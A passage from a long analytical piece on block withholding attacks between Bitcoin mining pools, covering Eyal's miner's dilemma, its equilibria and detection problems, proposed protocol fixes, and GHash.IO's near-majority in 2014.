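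An attacker can also split its machines among many accounts and replace them often. In Eyal's example, each account has enough computing power to find one full proof a year on average, and the attacker closes it after a month. At the 2014 subsidy, each account would earn about 0.07 bitcoins a day, and 92% of honest miners of the same size would also find no full proof in a month.

Emin Gün Sirer, a computer scientist at Cornell who took part in the 2015 discussion, thought checking identities would not help much, because an attacker could register its servers under different people's names. He thought the threat was useful, since it discourages pools from growing by signing up everyone who applies. Todd thought it favoured big pools, which can check identities, go to court and run statistical tests that smaller pools cannot. The difference between 24 days and 16 months supports Todd's point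 about statistical tests.

A technical remedy would be to stop members from recognising a full proof. One participant in the discussion suggested that the pool commit to a random number in each block, and that a block be valid only if its hash also passed a second test using that number. A member who did not know the number could not tell which proofs to withhold. Bitcoin Optech, a newsletter on Bitcoin's technical development, calls this general idea oblivious shares. Oblivious shares would require a change to Bitcoin's rules, which no pool can make alone.

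### From sabotage to profit

Meni Rosenfeld described block withholding in 2011 as sabotage that costs the attacker money. The attacker cannot use the full proofs it discards, and in a pool that divides up the blocks it finds, discarding them also reduces the attacker's own payout. In the example above, the pool finds blocks with 20% of the hashrate but splits the rewards among members who have 22.4%, so each member, including the attacker, earns only 89% of the normal amount.

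In 2012 a developer asked on the mailing list whether withholding blocks could pay better than mining normally. Luke-Jr (2012) answered in *Defeating the block withholding attack* that this depended on the pool's payment rule, but that an attacker always had the benefit of hurting the pool. As late as June 2014, wizkid057 wrote that the Eligius attacker gained nothing directly.

This reasoning leaves out the attacker's other machines. Discarded full proofs never reach the network, so the difficulty falls as if the infiltrating machines were switched off, and every miner still producing blocks earns more. An attacker with enough machines mining honestly elsewhere can gain more on those than it loses on the infiltrators.

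Courtois and Bahack considered an attacker with 20% of the network's mining power who uses half of it to withhold blocks in all the other pools and mines honestly with the rest. They calculated that this even split is best and that the attacker earns about 6% more than other miners for the same mining power. Part of that gap comes from the other miners' losses, since the attacker receives 20.99% of all rewards, 4.9% more than its fair 20%, while the others earn 1.2% less than their fair share.

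### One pool attacks another

Eyal turned this into a game between pools. In its simplest version, pool 1 can infiltrate pool 2, pool 2 cannot strike back, and everyone else mines honestly. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the two pools' fractions of the network's hashrate, and *x* the fraction of the network that pool 1 sends into pool 2. Only 1 − *x* of the hashrate now produces blocks, and once the difficulty has adjusted, this part earns the whole reward:

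pool 1's income from its own blocks = (*m*₁ − *x*) ÷ (1 − *x*)

pool 2's income from its blocks = *m*₂ ÷ (1 − *x*)

Pool 2 divides its income among its own members and the infiltrators, who together make up *m*₂ + *x*. Eyal measures the result by revenue density, a member's average revenue divided by what the same machines would earn alone if nobody attacked. The honest level is 1. For pool 2's members it is:

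*r*₂ = *m*₂ ÷ ((1 − *x*) × (*m*₂ + *x*))

Pool 1 adds what its infiltrators bring home, *x* × *r*₂, to the income from its own blocks and divides the total among its members. After some rearranging:

*r*₁ = (*m*₁ − *x*²/(*m*₂ + *x*)) ÷ (*m*₁ × (1 − *x*))

The term *x*²/(*m*₂ + *x*) is the attack's cost to pool 1, and dividing by 1 − *x* accounts for the benefit of lower difficulty. The cost grows with the square of *x* and the benefit roughly in proportion to *x*, so a small enough attack is always profitable. If each pool has 20% of the network's mining power and pool 1 moves 0.1% of the network's power into pool 2, the benefit is about 40 times the cost, because pool 2's members bear nearly all of the loss. Eyal concludes that it is never a Nash equilibrium for no pool to attack.

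As *x* grows, the infiltrators dilute their own pay more and more. The best *x* is:

*x* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁*m*₂ − √(*m*₂² × (1 − *m*₁ − *m*₁*m*₂))) ÷ (*m*₁ + *m*₂ − 1)

When each pool has 20% of the network's mining power, this is (0.16 − 0.1744) ÷ (−0.6), or about 0.024. Pool 1 does best by sending 2.4% of the network's mining power, roughly an eighth of its own. The next table gives the results for a pool with 20% attacking victims of different sizes.

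| Size of pool 2 | Best *x* | Pool 1's revenue density | Pool 2's members | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 1.006 | 0.905 | 1.012 |
| 20% | 2.4% | 1.011 | 0.915 | 1.025 |
| 40% | 4.9% | 1.023 | 0.937 | 1.051 |

The miners outside both pools gain about twice as much as the attacker relative to their size, without taking part in the attack. If each pool has 20% of the network's mining power and the subsidy is 450 bitcoins a day, pool 2's members lose 7.6 bitcoins a day. Pool 1, the attacker, gets 1.0 of these and the outsiders get 6.6. The attacker therefore receives little of what its rival loses, though it still earns more than it would by mining honestly.

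An attacker gains more from a larger pool, which lends some support to Sirer's view that withholding puts pressure on big pools. Fees reduce the gain, because the infiltrators pay them too. If pool 2 charges a fee *f*, the formulas above imply that an attack is profitable only if *m*₁ is larger than *f*. A 4% fee would deter any attacker with less than 4% of the network, but would only lower the best gain of an attacker with 20% from 1.1% to 0.7%.

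### Two weeks of losses first

The attacker gains nothing until the difficulty falls. Until then the network finds blocks more slowly, and pool 1 bears the cost of the attack without the benefit. In the case with two pools of 20%:

| | Revenue density before the adjustment | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 (attacker) | 0.987 | 1.011 |
| Pool 2's members | 0.893 | 0.915 |
| Everyone else | 1.000 | 1.025 |

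Until the mining difficulty adjusts, pool 1 earns 1.3% less than it would by mining honestly. If the attack begins right after one adjustment, the next comes 14.3 days later, and by then pool 1 has earned about 16.5 bitcoins less. After that it earns about one bitcoin a day more than by mining honestly, so it needs another 16 days to break even, a month after the attack began.

Banerjee, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2022), in *The Tragedy of the Miners*, argue that this delay removes the dilemma altogether. By their account, recovering the initial loss takes at least as long as the wait for the first adjustment, and often several times as long. In their main example, two pools have 40% each, the attacker sends over a third of its machines, and recovery takes 57.5 days.

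However, their formula overstates the loss by counting it twice, once because the infiltrators deliver no blocks and again because the network therefore finds fewer. With that corrected, the attacker in their example recovers its loss in about 23 days. An attacker recovers faster from a smaller attack. In the case with two pools of 20%, an attacker that sends 1% of the network's mining power to the other pool instead of 2.4% recovers its loss 4.4 days after the adjustment, and then earns 0.8% more than by mining honestly.

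Contrary to another claim by Banerjee and colleagues, an attacker who stops after the first adjustment can recover the loss, because the difficulty stays low for the next 2,016 blocks. If pool 1 brings its infiltrators back at that point, all its machines earn 2.5% more than normal for nearly two weeks. That is worth about 30 bitcoins, more than the 16.5 it lost.

Their point about uncertainty is stronger. Pool 2's members can see they are earning less than they should, and some will leave. If half of them move elsewhere after the first adjustment and pool 1 changes nothing, its gain drops from 1.1% to less than 0.1%. A 1% gain is also small compared with the ordinary swings in difficulty, which twice exceeded 7% in November 2026.

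### When the pool pays a fixed price

Eyal's formulas assume that pools divide up the rewards from the blocks they find, but many large pools now pay a fixed price for each partial proof, a scheme called pay-per-share. *All-out Attack* (Doger and Ulukus, 2026) lists Foundry USA (25–28% of the hashrate), AntPool (19–21%) and F2Pool (12–14%) among them. Rosenfeld concluded that withholding blocks from such a pool harms its manager without raising the attacker's income, but Doger and Ulukus show that this is true only while the difficulty stays the same.

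Under pay-per-share, the infiltrators do not dilute their own pay, because the manager owes them the full price however many blocks the pool finds. They lose only the payment for the full proofs they withhold. At the late-November difficulty, with partial proofs set a million times harder than the easiest level, that is one payment in 145 million. Since the initial loss practically disappears, the attacker has no reason to keep some machines mining honestly and does best to send all its machines into the pool.

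If the attacker has a fraction α of the network, its income rises from α to α/(1 − α) of the network's normal reward after the difficulty adjusts. An attacker with 20% earns 25% more, and so does every honest miner per unit of hashrate. The manager bears the full cost of the attacker's income. If the pool's honest members also have 20% of the network, the manager loses 90 bitcoins a day before the adjustment and 112.5 afterwards. Later versions of the attack, in which the attacker releases a hidden block at a well-chosen moment, earn more under the older payment rules but not here.

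An attack of this size would within three days exhaust the 270 bitcoins that Rosenfeld's formula requires a manager to hold at a 4% fee. The pool would find only half of the blocks it expected, and that shortfall would stand out after a single day.

A small attacker could continue for much longer. A miner with 1% of the network, divided among many accounts, would cost a pay-per-share manager about 4.5 bitcoins a day while raising its own income by only 0.045 bitcoins a day. Honest members would see no drop in pay to alert them, because the manager covers the loss until the money runs out.

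## Two pools attacking each other: the miner's dilemma

When pool 1 infiltrated pool 2 in the last example, pool 2 could not strike back. Eyal's main result concerns two pools that can each infiltrate the other. Suppose again that each has 20% of the network's hashrate, and that the other 60% belongs to miners who mine honestly and whom nobody can infiltrate. Let *x*₁ be the fraction of the network that pool 1 sends into pool 2, and *x*₂ the fraction that pool 2 sends into pool 1. Only 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ of the hashrate still produces blocks, so once the difficulty has adjusted:

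pool 1's income from its own blocks: *R*₁ = (*m*₁ − *x*₁) ÷ (1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

Pool 2's income from its blocks, *R*₂, has the same form. Each pool adds the pay that its infiltrators bring home, then divides the total among its own members and the rival's infiltrators. The revenue densities are therefore:

*r*₁ = (*R*₁ + *x*₁ × *r*₂) ÷ (*m*₁ + *x*₂)

*r*₂ = (*R*₂ + *x*₂ × *r*₁) ÷ (*m*₂ + *x*₁)

Each density depends on the other, because money now flows both ways. Eyal proves that these flows settle down as long as neither pool changes its infiltration. Solving the two equations gives:

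*r*₁ = (*m*₁*m*₂ + *m*₁*x*₁ − *x*₁² − *x*₁*x*₂) ÷ ((1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) × (*m*₁*m*₂ + *m*₁*x*₁ + *m*₂*x*₂))

### From the first attack to the equilibrium

In Eyal's model, the pools take turns choosing the infiltration rate that maximizes their own revenue given the other's current rate. Pool 1 begins by sending 2.39% of the network's mining power into pool 2, which raises its own density to 1.011 and cuts pool 2's to 0.915. Pool 2's best reply is to send 2.27% back, which raises its density only to 0.925 but lowers pool 1's to 0.929. Pool 1 then reduces its attack slightly, and within another move or two both pools settle at 2.28%, where neither can gain by changing its rate.

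Alkalay-Houlihan and Shah (2019), in *The Pure Price of Anarchy of Pool Block Withholding Attacks*, give an exact formula for this point. If each of two equal pools has 1/*k* of the network, each sends:

*x* = (2*k* − 1 − √(4*k*² − 4*k* − 7)) ÷ (4*k*)

With *k* = 5 this is (9 − √73)/20, or 0.0228. Each pool's infiltrators then earn exactly what the pool pays the rival's infiltrators, so these payments cancel out. But each pool now looks for blocks with only 17.7% of the network's hashrate instead of 20%. Since 4.6% of the hashrate no longer produces blocks, each pool finds 17.7/95.4, or 18.6%, of the blocks, and its members earn 92.8% of their fair income. With a subsidy of 450 bitcoins a day, each pool loses about 6.4 bitcoins daily, and the miners outside both pools gain 12.9.

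Each cell of the completed table of outcomes lists pool 1's revenue density first and pool 2's second.

| | Pool 2 mines honestly | Pool 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Pool 1 mines honestly** | 1, 1 | 0.915, 1.011 |
| **Pool 1 attacks** | 1.011, 0.915 | 0.928, 0.928 |

If pool 2 is honest, pool 1 earns 1.011 by attacking and 1 by not attacking. If pool 2 attacks, pool 1 earns 0.928 by attacking and 0.915 by not attacking. Attacking is dominant for both, and both end up worse off than if neither had attacked. The payoffs are in the same order as for Rose and Bill's caps, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, which Eyal named the miner's dilemma. But Rose gains as much by exploiting Bill as she loses if both keep their caps, whereas a pool gains 1.1% from a one-sided attack and loses 7.2% in a mutual one.

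### When one pool is larger

The formulas above also cover pools of different sizes. The next table gives three equilibria.

| Pool sizes | Larger sends | Smaller sends | Larger pool's density | Smaller pool's density | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.928 | 0.928 | 1.048 |
| 30% and 10% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.976 | 0.860 | 1.035 |
| 60% and 20% | 12.9% | 5.1% | 1.023 | 0.711 | 1.220 |

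When two pools attack each other, the smaller one is always hurt more. A pool with 60% of the network's mining power earns more when both attack than when neither does, and Eyal found that this happens only when a pool has a strict majority. The game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because the larger pool has no reason to want a truce. In practice, a pool of that size could earn even more by ignoring everyone else's blocks.

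Eyal looked for the equilibrium at the point where neither pool would gain from a small change in its infiltration. Alkalay-Houlihan and Shah showed that this method fails when one pool is very large, because the smaller pool may then do best by not attacking. If two pools make up the whole network and one has at least 80% of it, the larger pool sends half its machines into the smaller pool, which sends none back. Wang and Chen (2021), in *The Tight Bound for Pure Price of Anarchy*, proved that two pools of any sizes have exactly one equilibrium.

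### More than two pools

Eyal also solved the game for any number of equal pools that all infiltrate one another. If there are *p* pools of size *m* and each sends *y* in total, divided equally among its rivals, each earns:

*r* = (*m* − *y*) ÷ (*m* × (1 − *p* × *y*))

The table applies his solution for *y* to pools with 20% each.

| Number of pools | Each sends | Hashrate withheld in total | Each pool's density | Everyone else |
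|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 0.928 | 1.048 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 9.2% | 0.933 | 1.101 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 14.2% | 0.959 | 1.166 |
| 5 | 4.0% | 20.0% | 1.000 | – |

Pools that attack each other lose income only to miners who aren't involved. When five pools make up the whole network, there are no such miners, and each pool earns as much as it would without the attacks. But a fifth of all machines then use electricity without producing blocks, so users have less effective hashrate securing the network.

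Alkalay-Houlihan and Shah therefore measure the damage in hashrate instead of income. They use the price of anarchy, which compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium. In this case, it is the two pools' total hashrate divided by the part that still produces blocks. For two pools with 20% each, it is 40/35.4, or 1.13. They proved that the ratio never exceeds 3 and conjectured that the limit was 2, which Wang and Chen later proved.

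The limit of 2 applies when two equal pools make up the whole network. Each then sends half its machines into the other. Neither loses income, and blocks still arrive every ten minutes, but an outsider would need only half as much hashrate as before to outpace the honest chain.

### Keeping the peace by threat

The pools in the table choose once. Real pools can change their infiltration at any time, so each can threaten to attack if the other does. Suppose that both mine honestly until one attacks, and that both then attack forever. Suppose also that every attack comes to light after one round. An attacker gains 0.0114 in the first round and loses 0.0717 in every later one. Let δ be what a pool thinks the next round's income is worth compared with the same income now. The threat keeps the peace if:

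0.0114 ≤ 0.0717 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.0717 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 0.0114/(0.0114 + 0.0717), or about 14%, so the threat fails only if a pool cares very little about the future. Even if a round lasted a year, a firm that planned to stay in business would value next year's income at far more than 14% of this year's.

A threat of endless mutual attack is not very believable, but a much shorter punishment can be enough to deter a pool from attacking. A pool loses as much in one month of mutual attack as it gains in about six months of attacking undetected. Retaliation also benefits the victim while the first attack continues, raising its density from 0.915 to 0.928.

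The weak point is the assumption that pools detect attacks. A pool with 20% of the network needs about 24 days to detect an attack of 2.4% with reasonable confidence. An attacker that sends only 1% keeps two thirds of the profit, and the same test takes more than four months to detect it. If the pool acted on weaker evidence, say a shortfall of two standard deviations instead of three, it would detect the larger attack in 11 days. But bad luck alone would cause a false alarm about once every 15 months, and each one could start a war with an innocent pool.

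A pool that is certain it is under attack still has to identify the attacker. The infiltrators look like ordinary members, and any of several rivals could have sent them. If a miner outside both pools infiltrates pool 2 and pool 2 blames pool 1, the pools' attacks on each other then raise the outsider's income by 4.8% for as long as they last. The 14% figure does not account for such third parties.

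A closed pool or a large miner working alone is harder still to deter, because nobody can infiltrate it in return.

### Withholding with forks

Both pools lose in the miner's dilemma because the attackers throw away blocks that would have earned money. In 2017 Yujin Kwon and four co-authors proposed an attack called fork after withholding, which uses some of these blocks. The infiltrator saves a full proof. If a miner outside both pools publishes a competing block, the infiltrator quickly submits the saved proof to the victim's manager, who publishes it. This splits the chain, and if the victim pool's block wins, the infiltrator gets a share of the reward for a block that plain withholding would have wasted. If no outside miner finds a block in time, the infiltrator discards the proof.

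*An Eye for an Eye* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2019) works out what happens when pools can choose between the two attacks. It assumes the best case for the attacker, in which the attacker's block wins every split. Both pools then choose forks, and the larger pool gains while the smaller one loses. Two equal pools each earn what they would have earned if neither had attacked. The paper's formulas give the following equilibria.

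| Pool sizes | Plain withholding | With forks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.928 and 0.928 | 1 and 1 |
| 30% and 10% | 0.976 and 0.860 | about 1.03 and 0.90 |

Under this assumption the outside miners gain nothing from the war, because the blocks they lose in the splits cancel the benefit of lower difficulty. One pool's gain is then the other's loss, so the two no longer lose jointly and there is no dilemma. A large pool could come out ahead by starting a war. If the attacker's blocks never won a split, the game would be the same as Eyal's. Real cases lie between the two, depending on how quickly the attacker's block spreads through the network.

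The threat of permanent war does not deter a large pool that expects to win. Kwon and colleagues therefore designed a rule under which an offender must accept its punishment without hitting back, after which both pools return to peace. Each pool tracks whether it and its rival followed the rule in the last period, and a pool that followed it attacks only a rival that did not. The punisher's attack must be large enough to make the offence unprofitable. Subject to that minimum, the punisher uses the smaller of the attack that does the offender as much harm as the offence did and the attack that earns the punisher the most.

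In the example with two pools of 20% and plain withholding, the offender earns 1.011 in the first period and 0.915 in the second, an average of 0.963, which is less than the 1 it would have earned by staying honest. Kwon and colleagues also simulated BTC.com, then the largest pool with about 25% of the hashrate, attacking four smaller pools at once. After one period of retaliation, it had lost 1.55% with plain withholding and 5.4% with forks.

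They proved that two sufficiently patient pools can both follow this rule in equilibrium. The patience needed grows with the difference in their sizes. But the pools can also attack each other forever in another equilibrium of the same game.

The rule works only if the victim can identify the attacker. Kwon and colleagues suggest doing this by placing a few machines in every rival pool and watching what they earn. An honest pool's payment per block depends only on its size. An attacking pool also passes on income from its victim, so its payments rise and fall with the victim's luck. They simulated withholding attacks with 0.5% of the network, using a month of hashrate data from two pools in early 2019. Payments at the attacking pool varied 85 to 177 times as much as normal at ViaBTC, and 22 to 36 times as much at BTC.com.

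This test depends on a payment rule that many of the largest pools no longer use. If a manager pays a fixed price for each partial proof, the members' income doesn't depend on what the manager earns elsewhere, so the test detects nothing.

Their method for detecting small attacks has a different problem. In their example, the attacker sends 0.5% of the network into a pool with 20%. Over 2,000 blocks, the pool's total of full proofs varies too much by chance to reveal the attack. They propose looking only at members who have been unlucky or have stayed briefly, who might add up to the missing 0.5%. Honest miners of that size would have only a 0.0045% chance of finding no full proof in that time. But a manager who selects accounts because they have found nothing cannot then treat their lack of full proofs as evidence of an attack. Selecting accounts by their short stay is sounder, at least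 until attackers learn to stay longer.

### Do pools attack each other?

Eyal wrote in 2014 that pools play this game every day and apparently choose not to attack. Little evidence of attacks has been published since. In 2019, Kwon and colleagues still used the 2014 attack on Eligius, which may have been an accident, as their example of withholding in practice. The managers who complained of threats at the Hong Kong workshop in 2015 did not say publicly who had made them. Bob McElrath, a participant in the developers' discussion, argued that only other miners could be behind them.

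Public data are not enough to determine whether large pools were withholding blocks from one another in 2025 or 2026. An outsider can compare the hashrate a pool reports with the blocks it finds. A pool with 25% of the network should find 13,140 blocks a year, with a standard deviation of 115, or 0.9%. Withholding by less than about 2.6% of the pool's machines would not stand out clearly even after a full year. A larger gap could also mean that the pool had exaggerated its hashrate or lost members. For example, departing members are a much more likely cause of Binance Pool's missing blocks in its last week than withholding, though either would explain them.

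If pools do mostly refrain from attacking each other, the reason may be a tacit truce, as Eyal suggests. The large losses from mutual attack make this plausible. He also thinks such a truce is unstable, since a single pool that miscalculates could end it. But a truce needs pools to know who broke it, which is difficult because infiltrators are anonymous.

Attacks may also be rare because they take a lot of trouble for a small gain. A manager cannot safely use ordinary members as infiltrators because, as Eyal points out, a disloyal member could keep the pay it collects from the rival. Wang and Chen add that such a member could secretly hand its full proofs to the rival's manager, since each one also counts as a partial proof and so earns a little extra. If every infiltrator did this, the attack would have no effect. A manager therefore needs machines of its own.

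In late November 2026, 2.28% of the network was about 24 EH/s, the output of about 88,000 Antminer S21 XPs. To hide these machines in small accounts replaced every month, as in Eyal's example, the attacker would need 1,200 accounts at any time and more than 14,000 over a year. Accounts that small would probably pay the rival's standard fee, without the discounts that large customers negotiate. The attack would earn about one extra bitcoin a day for a pool that already takes in 90, and the pool would lose money until the difficulty fell.

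Competition for members makes an attack more attractive than these figures suggest. Even before the difficulty adjusts, the victim's members earn about 10% less than the attacker's, and some may move to the attacking pool. Eyal left this competition out of his model.

The other is the spread of fixed prices. When both pools pay a fixed price for each partial proof, pool 1's infiltrators earn the full price at pool 2, and pool 1's manager has to pay the full price to pool 2's infiltrators. Counting each manager and its members together and ignoring fees, pool 1's revenue density is:

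*r*₁ = (*m*₁ − *x*₂) ÷ (*m*₁ × (1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂))

Pool 1's own infiltration, *x*₁, now appears only in the denominator, so sending more machines always raises its payoff. If neither pool can send more than 2.4% of the network, the payoffs become 1.025 for attacking alone, 0.902 for being attacked without attacking back, and 0.924 for each pool when both attack. The gain from attacking alone is more than twice as large as under Eyal's rule, and the patience needed to keep both pools from attacking rises from 14% to about 25%. If both pools could send all their machines, neither would find any blocks and both managers would go bankrupt.

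For pools that divide up the blocks they find, the cost and effort of an attack probably explain better than a truce why a manager would pass up a 1% gain that requires 14,000 false accounts a year. This argument is weaker for pools that pay fixed prices, whose members also would not notice an attack. Nobody outside the management of these pools can rule out that some attacks go unreported.

### Fixing the rules

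In December 2015 Todd proposed changing Bitcoin's rules to end the problem. He favoured a design by the developer Luke-Jr in which a hidden second test stops members from recognising full proofs. The member looks for a block hash below a target *D* times easier than the network's. The block is valid only if a second hash, which also depends on the manager's secret number, falls in the lowest 1/*D* of the possible range.

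Finding a block takes as much work as before. If *D* is 1,000, a member who wants to withhold one block has to discard about 1,000 good candidates, and the manager can see that they are missing. An account could then collect only about 0.02 bitcoins, instead of 21.6, before the manager had good evidence that it was withholding blocks.

Getting everyone to adopt it is difficult. Luke-Jr's design is a hard fork, a change that older software rejects, so all users would have to upgrade. Todd wanted to include it with an increase in block size that developers were already discussing. A participant called jl2012 instead outlined a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that older software still accepts. Blocks would have to pass an extra test that would reject about 1% of them at first and 15 out of every 16 after ten years.

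Another participant, Tier Nolan, pointed out the danger for anyone who did not upgrade. If the new test rejected nine blocks out of ten, miners with 85% of the hashrate who followed it would produce valid blocks only as fast as 8.5% of the hashrate did under the old rules. An attacker with the other 15% could build a longer chain that older software would accept. Eric Lombrozo argued that any fix must hide part of the difficulty from the miner. He later concluded that a soft fork was possible but almost certainly more trouble than it was worth, and that Luke-Jr's hard fork was simpler.

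Kwon and colleagues note that hiding the result from members would also let a manager discard blocks that members had found and profit from its own machines elsewhere, and the members could not tell.

Nolan also suggested that each block name the pool it is for, so that a manager could not secretly use its members' machines to attack a rival. The manager could still attack with its own machines. Rosenfeld had earlier proposed that a manager test a member by assigning a task that the manager knows leads to a full proof and checking whether the member submits it. This also needs a change to the block format.

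Pools can also protect themselves without changing Bitcoin, by paying a bonus to whoever finds a block. In *Discouraging Pool Block Withholding Attacks in Bitcoins*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) let a pool hold back part of each reward for the member who found the full proof and divide the rest in proportion to work. Infiltrators never get the bonus because they never submit a full proof. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that mining honestly is an equilibrium for any number of pools if every pool holds back a fraction of the reward at least as large as the largest pool's fraction of the hashrate.

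A pool with 20% of the network that moves one machine into a rival to infiltrate it loses the blocks that machine would have found. Difficulty then falls, and the pool's other machines recover 20% of that loss, so the move costs the pool 80% of what the machine would earn honestly. If the rival pays ordinary members only 80% of its income in proportion to work, infiltrating it is no longer profitable.

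Chen and colleagues also prove that honest mining is the only equilibrium for two pools that together have less than a third of the network's mining power. The result doesn't cover two pools with 20% each, which together have 40%.

The largest pool in 2026 has up to 28% of the hashrate, so a pool that wanted full protection would have to hold back 28% of its rewards for the bonus. The owner of one S21 XP is unlikely ever to find a block, and without finding one would earn 28% less than under the usual rules. That owner joined a pool for steady income and could easily move to one without a bonus, so a pool that paid the bonus would lose its smallest members first.

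### Whether the threat is useful

Some people oppose fixing the dilemma. Eyal argues that it could be good for Bitcoin. If open pools attacked one another, their members would earn less and would leave for closed pools that admit only people they trust. Since people trust only a limited number of others, he expects closed pools to be small and the hashrate to spread out. In the 2015 discussion, Sirer, who had welcomed the pressure on large pools, called Luke-Jr's proposal a terrible idea for the same reason.

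Jonathan Toomim, another participant, openly approved of attacks on any pool that had grown dangerously large. He argued that miners have a natural reason to stay small, since a large miner's new machines reduce the income of its existing ones. A pool does not lose income this way when it signs up someone else's machine.

A large pool might try to escape attack by posing as several smaller ones. Eyal argued that this would not help, since an attacker would infiltrate each of the smaller pools in proportion to its size. Jannes Faber objected that this holds only for an attacker who targets every pool, because someone who wanted to punish only oversized pools would not know that any existed. Eyal did not endorse attacks, and wrote that it was "not great to rely on the potential of attacks" to keep pools in check.

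Under these formulas, withholding hurts small pools more than large ones. In a one-sided attack, members of a small victim lose a larger share of their income than members of a large one. In a mutual attack between pools with 30% and 10%, the larger loses 2.4% and the smaller 14%. If forks are possible, the larger may gain. A miner worried about attacks would therefore do better to join the larger pool, the opposite of what Sirer hoped for.

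Todd made a related objection that the failure of open pools would favor large mining firms, which have enough machines to mine alone, where nobody can withhold blocks from them. An owner of a few machines who leaves an open pool must either wait decades for a block or find a closed pool whose members trust a stranger. Some owners might join small closed pools, as Eyal expects, but others would probably stop mining, leaving the large firms with a larger share of the network.

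## Pools that neared a majority: GHash.IO in 2014 and Qubic on Monero in 2025

Attacks by rivals don't reliably stop a pool from growing too large, but its own members can also stop it, because a miner can switch to another pool within minutes. A pool with more than half of the hashrate can rewrite recent transaction history, and fear of that may lower the price of the coin its members earn. This gives members a reason to leave as the pool nears half, though they may prefer to stay if it pays better than its rivals. Miners at GHash.IO, a Bitcoin pool, faced this choice in June 2014. In 2025 a project called Qubic offered miners extra pay to join a campaign against Monero, a smaller currency designed to hide who pays whom.

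### GHash.IO passes half

GHash.IO opened in July 2013. Its owner, the exchange CEX.IO, also sold fractions of mining machines that worked in the pool. Independent miners could join without paying a fee. Early in 2014 the pool came close to half of the hashrate, and its operators promised never to attack the network. According to SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014), they also promised to stay below 40%, but the pool's own document with that figure dates from July, so the article may have combined two separate promises.

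*How a Mining Monopoly Can Attack Bitcoin* (2014), a post on Sirer's blog Hacking Distributed, reports that in June GHash.IO held a majority for 12 hours, later for 12 and a half, and then for nearly a day, when it reached 55%. The post interprets the lengthening spells as a test of how much the public would accept, but luck explains them about as well. A pool with exactly half of the hashrate finds 72 of a day's 144 blocks on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and would reach 55% about one day in seven. A pool with 45% would do so only about one day in 90. GHash.IO's share of the hashrate was therefore close to half, and possibly just under it.

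The price of bitcoin dropped by as much as 11% in 12 hours, according to Finance Magnates' *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit*. Peter Todd sold half of his bitcoins. On 13 June BitFury, a company that ran industrial mining farms, announced that it would withdraw more than 1 PH/s, about 1% of the network's hashrate, from the pool. Three days later the pool's share was down to 31%, according to CoinDesk's *Ghash.io*. A fall of 24 percentage points is too large to be chance, so either BitFury moved far more than it had announced or many other members left too.

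People disagreed about how much danger the network had been in. Gavin Andresen, then Bitcoin's best-known developer, argued that a majority pool could only reverse its own payments or stop everyone's. Hacking Distributed described subtler options, such as ignoring a few percent of the nearest rival's blocks and blaming slow connections. The pool could also leave out wealthy users' payments unless they paid a high fee, while still accepting other miners' blocks that contained them. If the pool had 55% of the hashrate, such a payment would wait 22 minutes on average instead of 10, and few people would notice. Freedom to Tinker (2014), a Princeton blog, suggested that a majority miner could impose a 5% fee on all payments or award itself a million new coins. The pool could enforce the fee by discarding every block that contains payments with lower fees, but even a majority cannot create coins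 at will.

Others thought the pool had too much to lose. Garratt and Hayes (2014), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calculated how much in *Bitcoin: How Likely Is a 51 Percent Attack?* At the prices of November 2014, a group with 51% of the hashrate took in $734,400 a day, spent about $300,000 on electricity and kept $434,066. If *d* is the weight the group gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's, an attack that ended this income would cost it:

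$434,066 × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

If *d* is 0.999, that is about $434 million. But the calculation treats the pool as a single firm that owns all its machines. GHash.IO charged no fee, so the profit on independent miners' machines went to those miners. If the operators owned a tenth of the machines, an attack would have cost them $43 million in lost mining profit, plus any damage to their exchange.

A commenter in the 2014 discussion thread *[tangential] Bitcoin* drew a more reassuring conclusion from the same fact, arguing that because the operators did not own most of the machines, members would leave as soon as the pool attacked and it would lose its majority. This works only if members notice the attack and enough of them then decide to leave.

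### When it pays a member to leave

Suppose a pool has 55 members, each with 1% of the network's hashrate. A member earns 100 a month in the pool and 98 elsewhere, because other pools charge a 2% fee. If the pool still has more than half of the hashrate at the end of the month, the coin loses a tenth of its value. At least five members have to leave to prevent that. The table lists what one member earns, depending on how many others leave.

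| Other members who leave | This member stays | This member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 90 | 88.2 |
| Exactly 4 | 90 | 98 |
| 5 or more | 100 | 98 |

A member gains by leaving only when exactly four others leave. The game therefore has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, exactly five members leave, and everyone earns 98 or 100. In the other, everyone earns 90 and nobody leaves, because a single exit would not bring the pool down to half. The first kind resembles the dark street, except that no member can solve the problem alone.

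Members cannot know how many others will leave, so each has to guess how likely its own exit is to end the pool's majority. With these numbers, leaving is worthwhile if that chance is above roughly one in five. Suppose the pool has 55,000 members, each with 0.001% of the network's computing power, and 5,000 have to leave to end the majority. Even if each member independently leaves with the probability that makes 5,000 exits the average, the chance that a given member's exit is decisive is about 0.6%. A member who also owns bitcoins worth ten months' income has more to lose from a falling price, but would still need a chance of nearly 2% for leaving to be worthwhile. Every small member therefore does best to stay, and the pool keeps its majority.

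A large member may be able to end the majority by itself, as when one firm in the pool has 6% of the network and 49 members have 1% each. If nobody else moves, the firm earns 98 by leaving and 90 by staying, so it leaves. The small members keep their free pool, and the coin keeps its full value.

This may explain why public pressure in 2014 focused on big miners such as BitFury and on the pool's operators. But if many small members also left that June, as the fall to 31% suggests, the game leaves out part of their motive. Some may have cared about Bitcoin beyond their own income. Others may have feared a larger fall in its price, or wanted to leave before anything went wrong.

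### The pledge to stay small

CEX.IO at first resisted limiting the pool. In a statement on 16 June, it opposed "temporary solutions", arguing that they would only delay the problem until GHash.IO or another pool approached half of the network's hash rate again. It also presented calls to turn miners away as a threat to fair competition, and proposed a meeting instead.

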